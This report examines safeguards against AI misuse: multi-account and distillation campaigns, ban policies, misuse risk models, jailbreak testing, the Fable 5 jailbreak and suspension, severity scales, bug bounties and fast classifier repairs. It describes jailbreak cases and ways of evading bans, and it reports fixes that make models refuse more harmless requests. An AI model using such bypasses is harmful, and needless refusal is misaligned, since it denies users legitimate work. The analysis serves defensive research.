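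Rate limits and bans depend on knowing which requests come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) simulates attackers who spread a project over accounts that the developer can't connect. An attacker that learned only from which requests the system allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that followed a fixed pattern. The results come from a dataset the researchers built, so the rates on a real service could be quite different.

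The researchers concluded that a developer in this position can't protect well against repeated attempts while blocking few honest users. To do both, it needs another signal or control, such as a reliable way to link accounts, proof of what the user has permission to do, or control over how the user carries out the model's answers.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Some of the clearest examples of attackers using many accounts come from companies accused of copying a competitor's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

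| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities it allegedly wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, or about 22 a day if spread over a month, which an office worker might easily send. A limit of 100 requests a day would not affect such an account. But some accounts must have been much busier. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each.

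Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. In Anthropic's example, one prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an attempt to collect training data.

Bans had a limited effect because the developers bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude and replace any account that Anthropic closes. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

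These figures are all Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them without the company's account records. Anthropic also had an interest in making the accusation, because copying hurts its business and it used the campaigns to argue for controls on exporting advanced chips. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported that the three developers had not yet replied to its requests for comment. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the developers' gains were "substantial", but the company could not say precisely how large they were.

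According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that the companies had spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one could detect the whole operation. This supports Anthropic's general account, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American developers.

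Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in its own September report. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's story, reports 151 million exchanges in one campaign by Alibaba. That is more than nine times the February total for all three developers. The campaigns may have grown despite the bans, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them. The summary also mentions stolen credit cards, which would weaken any cap on accounts per card. Neither September disclosure measures how common distillation is across China's AI industry, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

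Anthropic responded to the February campaigns by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and sharing technical evidence with other developers and cloud providers. It also strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types that fraudsters had exploited most often. The company was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

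### Wrongly banned users and private records

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a developer that closed accounts at the first flag would have a 63% chance of banning a customer who sent 1,000 harmless pictures. If it waited for ten flags, the chance would be less than one in a million.

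That large improvement depends on false positives occurring at random, but some users get far more of them than others. If the classifiers wrongly flag 5% of a security researcher's requests, and the researcher sends 100 requests a day, they will reach ten flags in about two days.

A wrongful ban is also worse than a wrongful block, because the user loses access to the whole service instead of one answer. If the account belongs to a company that built a product on the model, the company's customers may lose that product too. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

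OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. Milder responses, such as closer monitoring or stricter blocking, give an honest user a better chance to sort out the problem before losing the account, but they also give a real attacker more time.

Linking accounts leads to further mistakes. Members of a family or a university department may share a payment card or network address, so one person's requests could count against all of them. When a developer closes a proxy network, it may also cut off customers who didn't know their reseller was breaking the rules.

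To link accounts and detect slow attacks, the developer has to keep information about every user, including those who have done nothing suspicious. This information can reveal who a user is. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers using data about their requests, and matched similar data from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. The same techniques could presumably identify an honest customer who had asked about an illness or a divorce.

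Chen, Carlini and Wagner reduced the privacy risk by storing a compressed description of each picture instead of the picture itself. But detecting a harmful project in a series of questions may require the actual text. The developer could keep only a risk score for each account and delete harmless exchanges early, but it couldn't then re-read a deleted question if a later one made it look suspicious.

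### Turning bans into an estimate of risk

A developer still has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough for release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help. If the model is capable, the developer needs to make a control case, arguing that the safeguards keep the risk low enough.

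*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for a hypothetical developer. The case covers novices with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer hires a red team to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. It pays the testers for success and gives them no shares in the company, so they have no financial reason to test the model less aggressively.

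If the developer banned testers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. The developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

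The hypothetical developer also updates its safeguards every 24 hours to resist jailbreaks it has discovered, so an attacker may need a new jailbreak the next day. *E*(*r*) is the time the attacker spends finding jailbreaks and replacing accounts over *r* requests.

Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would make *Q* requests a day. After *r* requests, the novice has spent *r*/*Q* days on the project. With safeguards, the same progress takes *E*(*r*) days longer. In symbols,

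*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*),

where *p*_pre and *p*_post are the chances of success after a given time, without and with safeguards.

The delay reduces risk because some people give up. If *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, the annual risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

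The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the "uplift", the risk the assistant adds.

The table gives a simplified example with invented figures. Each year, 100 people make an attempt, and anyone who finishes the necessary work has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, the assistant shortens the work from 360 days to 60. The safeguards add ten bans and 60 days of searching for jailbreaks.

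| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 360 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 30% | 3 |
| Safeguards, with six days to replace each account | 180 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Safeguards, with a few minutes to replace each account | 120 | 12% | 1.2 |

If replacing an account takes six days, the protected assistant adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. If it takes a few minutes, the assistant adds 1.1, nearly three times as many, even though the classifiers are equally good.

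Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. But a person with money can save time by buying accounts or a finished jailbreak, so they give the red team a cash budget and access to black markets. The 180 accounts in the earlier example would cost $3,600, well within a novice's maximum budget of almost $30,000.

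They call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of biological safeguards showed that the time needed to find a jailbreak can vary greatly between models. Choosing cautious values for every input can also cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

The model includes only the harm done by attackers. A developer could lower its estimated risk by closing accounts at the slightest suspicion, and the estimate would leave out the harm to honest users who lost access. Mistakes could have even worse consequences in the hypothetical developer's system, where staff review the most serious cases and report those users to the authorities.

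The model also relies on attempts being independent, which stops being true if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The researchers therefore simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The hypothetical developer had committed to strengthening its safeguards or restricting access within one month, so it would have acted in time. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues left for future work.

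## Testing the finished system and repairing it after release

Developers usually test a fix first on the attack that prompted it. A good result is weak evidence that the fix will stop other attacks, and no evidence about how it affects honest users. In an example with invented figures, a developer repairs a model after someone reports a jailbreak, then runs five tests.

| What the developer measures | Before the fix | After the fix |
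|---|---|---|
| Success of the reported attack | 80% | 1% |
| Success of reworded versions of it | 75% | 10% |
| Success of a type of attack left out of the fix's training | 60% | 55% |
| Success of attackers who can study the fix and revise their attacks | 85% | 70% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.5% | 2% |

The fix works against one attack and close variants of it, but it has little effect on other attacks and makes the system refuse four times as many harmless requests. A developer that ran only the first test would wrongly think it had solved the problem.

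### Attacks the fix has not seen

To test whether a fix works on unfamiliar attacks, the developer has to leave whole types of attack out of training. Setting aside a few examples of each type isn't enough, because they would resemble the ones used in training. If the fix fails on a held-back type and the developer keeps adjusting it until it passes, the developer has in effect trained on that type and needs a new one for the next test.

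A real attacker can adapt to each refusal, but even a well-chosen set of held-back attacks is fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Earlier tests, which used fixed attacks or weak generic ones, had found attack success rates near zero for the majority of these defences.

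*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer defences. One adaptive attack succeeded 50% of the time against an AI agent with no added defence. Two defences designed to stop jailbreaks reduced that to 39.9% and 35.2%, so they prevented only about 20% and 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The result of an adaptive test depends on how long the attackers worked and what they could see, so it means little unless the developer reports both. It also depends on the type of misuse tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours to break, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that averaged the two times would understate its protection against biological misuse and overstate its protection against other harmful content.

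### A public jailbreak that still worked

Developers should also keep the jailbreaks they learn about and rerun them on every new model. New training can undo an old repair, and a model trained from scratch may never have had it. They should try each attack many times, because the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 150 tries to be 95% sure of catching a jailbreak that still works once in 50 tries.

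One attempt would have been enough to jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weights model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the model for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried an unmodified jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on all their requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

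The researchers estimated that an attacker would need about 15 minutes to use it. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes of effort, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were detailed enough to be useful.

DeepSeek either didn't rerun the old jailbreak or released V4-Pro despite the result, and outsiders can't tell which. If DeepSeek tested only direct requests, V4-Pro would have had a perfect score.

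Struppek and colleagues stress that nobody can patch copies of an open-weights model after release. But they ran their tests through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could still add a classifier or block the known prompt.

### A fix that outside testers could not check

Outsiders who find a jailbreak are well placed to test the repair because they know how the attack works, can try variations on it and have no stake in the launch date. But they need access to the version that customers will use, and a mistake in setting up that version can waste the test.

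This happened with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including those where the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version OpenAI gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

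OpenAI reported that its launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other outside red-teaming campaigns. That was the right configuration to test, but those jailbreaks did not include AISI's. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.5 to the public before any outsider had confirmed that it had fixed the most serious jailbreak described in the model's system card.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and that only one earlier model had completed the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could break into a well-protected one.

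The configuration tested matters because the safeguards on a commercial model have many parts. With GPT-5.5, the model refuses some requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI system reviews those to determine whether to block the reply. OpenAI also gives approved users fewer restrictions, and its rules for acting against accounts differ between products. Testing without the second system would make the safeguards look weaker than they were, while testing on accounts with stricter settings than ordinary ones would make them look stronger.

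A developer can reduce this risk by recording the version and settings of every part, and by sending a few requests with known results before the testers start. If the system answers a request it should block, the developer can correct the setup first. The developer can also repeat part of the test on the live service after launch, since engineers may change a setting during the release.

OpenAI had AISI test GPT-5.6 in several rounds, with fixes between them. This lets testers try each repair, though the last round can still turn up a new jailbreak when no time is left to check the fix.

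### Claude Fable 5 before and after launch

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had far more outside testing than most models, but the US government forced it off the market three days after launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

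None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic took this as evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model, but it also said that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which work only in particular circumstances, and eventually a universal one. It planned to make universal jailbreaks very difficult to find and to use monitoring to detect and stop attacks that succeeded.

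Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version for approved partners. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which offered Fable 5 through its cloud service, used a series of prompts to obtain information about cyberattacks that the safeguards should have withheld. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior government officials on Thursday, according to media reports summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The reports also mentioned government concern about unauthorised access from China, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for what followed.

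Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports two accounts of Friday, June 12, which differ on how much chance Anthropic had to respond. An official told Axios that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details.

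The export-control order arrived early that evening. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic, and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, described this as the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

### Was the bypass minor?

In its statement that day, Anthropic argued that the government had misunderstood a narrow jailbreak. The company said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other available models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all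 new releases.

The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but objected to using that power without a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

After more than two weeks of further investigation, Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models. Even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5. Anthropic therefore said the bypass reached only into the safety margin.

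That description fits the search for known flaws better than it fits the exploit code. Anthropic puts exploit development in the high-risk category of uses that Fable 5 should block, along with breaking into networks. A simple demonstration may be much less dangerous than a working attack, and if Haiku 4.5 can write the demonstration, attackers gained nothing new. But the safeguards still let through a kind of output that Anthropic says it intends to block.

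The two sides may also have been judging different things. Anthropic judged the technique by what the Amazon researchers had obtained with it. An official who had just learned of it might also worry about what else someone could obtain with it, since Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to approved partners. The report alone wasn't enough to settle that question, which would require further tests of the same technique on harder targets.

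Independent opinion was divided or uncertain. CNAS wrote two weeks later that the severity of the flaw remained contested, and noted that Anthropic had neither immediately fixed the jailbreak nor withdrawn the model when officials raised it. Its summary also mentions jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies. By June 15, some cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The magazine later covered the subject again in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

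According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. But this is Anthropic's account of the centre's judgement, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious gap.

### The new classifier and the return

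The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

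The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That is a high rate for a single attempt but less reassuring for repeated ones. If 1% of attempts pass and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If 1% of attempts passed, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one pass after 69 attempts. If the pass rate were 0.1%, which a block rate of "over 99%" also allows, the chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts would fall to about 10%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

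Even in the very small fraction of cases that get through, Anthropic said, the model may give too little detail to help an attacker. If so, the 63% is the chance of getting any reply, and the chance of getting a dangerous one is lower. This claim rests on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as enough detail. To check it, an outside tester would need to collect many of the replies that get through and have security experts grade them.

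Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. The new classifier may therefore have hindered attackers very little for these flaws. The classifier would help more if the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive when it first launched. A developer under pressure to restore a suspended model has a strong reason to accept false positives, because a second jailbreak could harm it far more than programmers' annoyance would.

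### An independent test four weeks later

At the end of July, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares four leading models, including Fable 5. The researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

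| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The researchers tested all four models the same way, so their comparison is more useful than each company's account of its improvement over its previous model. The comparison suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were strong against widely known techniques.

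A model can resist every combination of known techniques and still fail against a person who invents a new one, so the result for GPT-5.6 Sol should be read narrowly. AISI's experts, who had more information than an ordinary attacker, found universal jailbreaks for it in every round of their own testing. FAR.AI acknowledges that its estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

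### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Developers and governments had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon technique justified withdrawing a model. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been preparing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's rating comes from adding its scores on four measures.

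| Measure | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak produces expert-level work with severe consequences, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
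| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

On Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, so the Amazon technique scores zero for capability gain. That zero makes its overall rating CJS-0, as it does for Log4Shell today, however easy the technique was to use. If no other model could have written the exploit code, the technique would score above zero for capability gain, and the other three measures would count too. It would get some credit for breadth because it worked on several flaws, but none for discoverability as long as Amazon kept it secret. Nearly the whole disagreement between Anthropic and the government is therefore about capability gain.

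Scoring a technique by its results so far can make it look safer than it is. If researchers try it only on programs with easy flaws, it will score zero even if it would also work on hard ones. A developer should try a reported technique on harder targets before rating it. The draft partly allows for this by letting raters raise a calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the weakness will take a long time to fix, or if attackers could combine it with another jailbreak that is still unfixed.

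Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. It argues that a standard measure of severity is most needed for problems that nobody expects to solve completely. It adds that software companies took two decades to learn this, while AI developers are having to learn it in months.

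For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also began setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. But a government is not obliged to accept a severity rating, especially one calculated by the company whose product is at risk. The scale would be more credible if the person who reported a jailbreak or an outside body also scored it.

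### Paying people to report jailbreaks

A bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to report a jailbreak to the developer instead of publishing or selling it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 was more selective. Researchers had to be invited or apply before they could submit universal jailbreaks, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*.

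An open bounty programme attracts more people and more kinds of attack, but the developer has to sort through more worthless reports. With a smaller group, the developer can check who the researchers are and exempt their accounts from the bans they could otherwise receive for testing attacks.

Prizes also need to grow as jailbreaks become harder to find. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its early classifiers. If FAR.AI is right that finding one for Fable 5 with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000, a $15,000 prize would leave less than $1,000 for the researcher's time, even if success were certain. FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. Still, a prize that attracted hundreds of people to a weak system may attract very few once the system is harder to break.

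A lack of reports is hard to interpret because it may mean either that the safeguards are good or that nobody has tried very hard to break them. Anthropic's 2025 results were informative because the company also published how many people took part and estimated how long they worked.

### Learning a repair from one example

A developer who receives a jailbreak report wants to quickly block related attacks as well as the reported prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could do this after seeing only one successful example of each type of attack.

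The researchers gave each example attack to a language model and had it write similar attacks aimed at other harmful goals, making 1,000 attempts for each type. They then trained a classifier on these attacks together with harmless requests. Because the classifier checks requests before they reach the main model, the developer doesn't have to retrain that model. The researchers also tried four other ways of using the same examples, such as having a language model write text patterns to block.

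They tested the repairs on six types of attack, using new examples of each type and altered versions that the classifier had not seen. Averaged over three chat models, the trained classifier reduced the attacks' success rate by 99.6% for new examples and 93.6% for altered versions. After a single example, the text patterns also worked well on familiar attacks, but they worked much less well on altered ones.

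Generating more examples improved the trained classifier considerably and barely increased refusals of harmless requests. That small increase may understate the problem, because the researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their original level and trained it on requests from the same public collection they used to measure refusals. A repair could cause more of these refusals on a real service whose users ask for different things.

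The researchers had also chosen the altered attacks in advance. An attacker facing the new classifier can keep changing the attack until something works, so the 93.6% is probably closer to a best case than to what a developer should expect against such attackers. The experiments used GPT-4o and two small open models, all from 2024 or earlier. Anthropic later included rapid response in its safeguards plan for models that might help with weapons, alongside classifiers, monitoring and a bug bounty.

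### Repairs in a day

Newer systems are designed to detect unfamiliar attacks and learn from them. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for requests unlike those in its training data and updates itself on new jailbreaks. Its accuracy varied by only 0.4% in either direction as it learned, so the updates did not noticeably erase what it had learned before. Without this stability, a repair for one attack could leave the classifier vulnerable to earlier ones again.

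This approach can miss a harmful request that looks ordinary. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, make that criticism and describe a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its commercial classifier. Sangfor's blue team, the staff who defend its product, collects new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. For new subjects of harm, the system also searches customer traffic by giving each conversation *x* a novelty score:

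*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ (1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′))).

Here *φ* turns a conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos measures how similar two such lists are, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction. The sum covers the *k* = 10 most similar conversations in the training data, so the score is high when even the nearest ones are quite different. The system keeps conversations that score above a threshold that only 1% of the training data would exceed. It then groups them by similarity and shows a group to the blue team only if it has at least 30 members. The team doesn't have to read every odd request, but it may never see a rare attack this way.

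After a person confirms a new threat, AI agents generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a jailbreak that disguises requests in an unusual writing style, the harmless examples use the same style, so the classifier doesn't learn to block everyone who writes that way. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples might discourage gambling. Other agents check the labels and give more weight to the kind of mistake the current classifier makes. The system then trains a new version of the classifier, tests it and either releases it or tries again.

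Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours, and the team could handle only three or four new threats a month. In two months, the new system dealt with 14 of 15 threats without people taking over the repair.

Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the company decided both what counted as harmful and when a threat counted as dealt with. One of the three new subjects in the published tests was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a political category that other countries might define very differently. A fast repair system that blocks jailbreaks can add disputed rules just as quickly.

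Faster training also shortens only part of the time during which attackers can use a weakness. In a hypothetical example, a developer takes five days to notice a new jailbreak and ten days to repair it. Cutting the repair to one day reduces the total from 15 days to six. An instant repair would save only one more day, so the developer would then gain more from finding jailbreaks sooner, through monitoring, outside testers or a better bounty.
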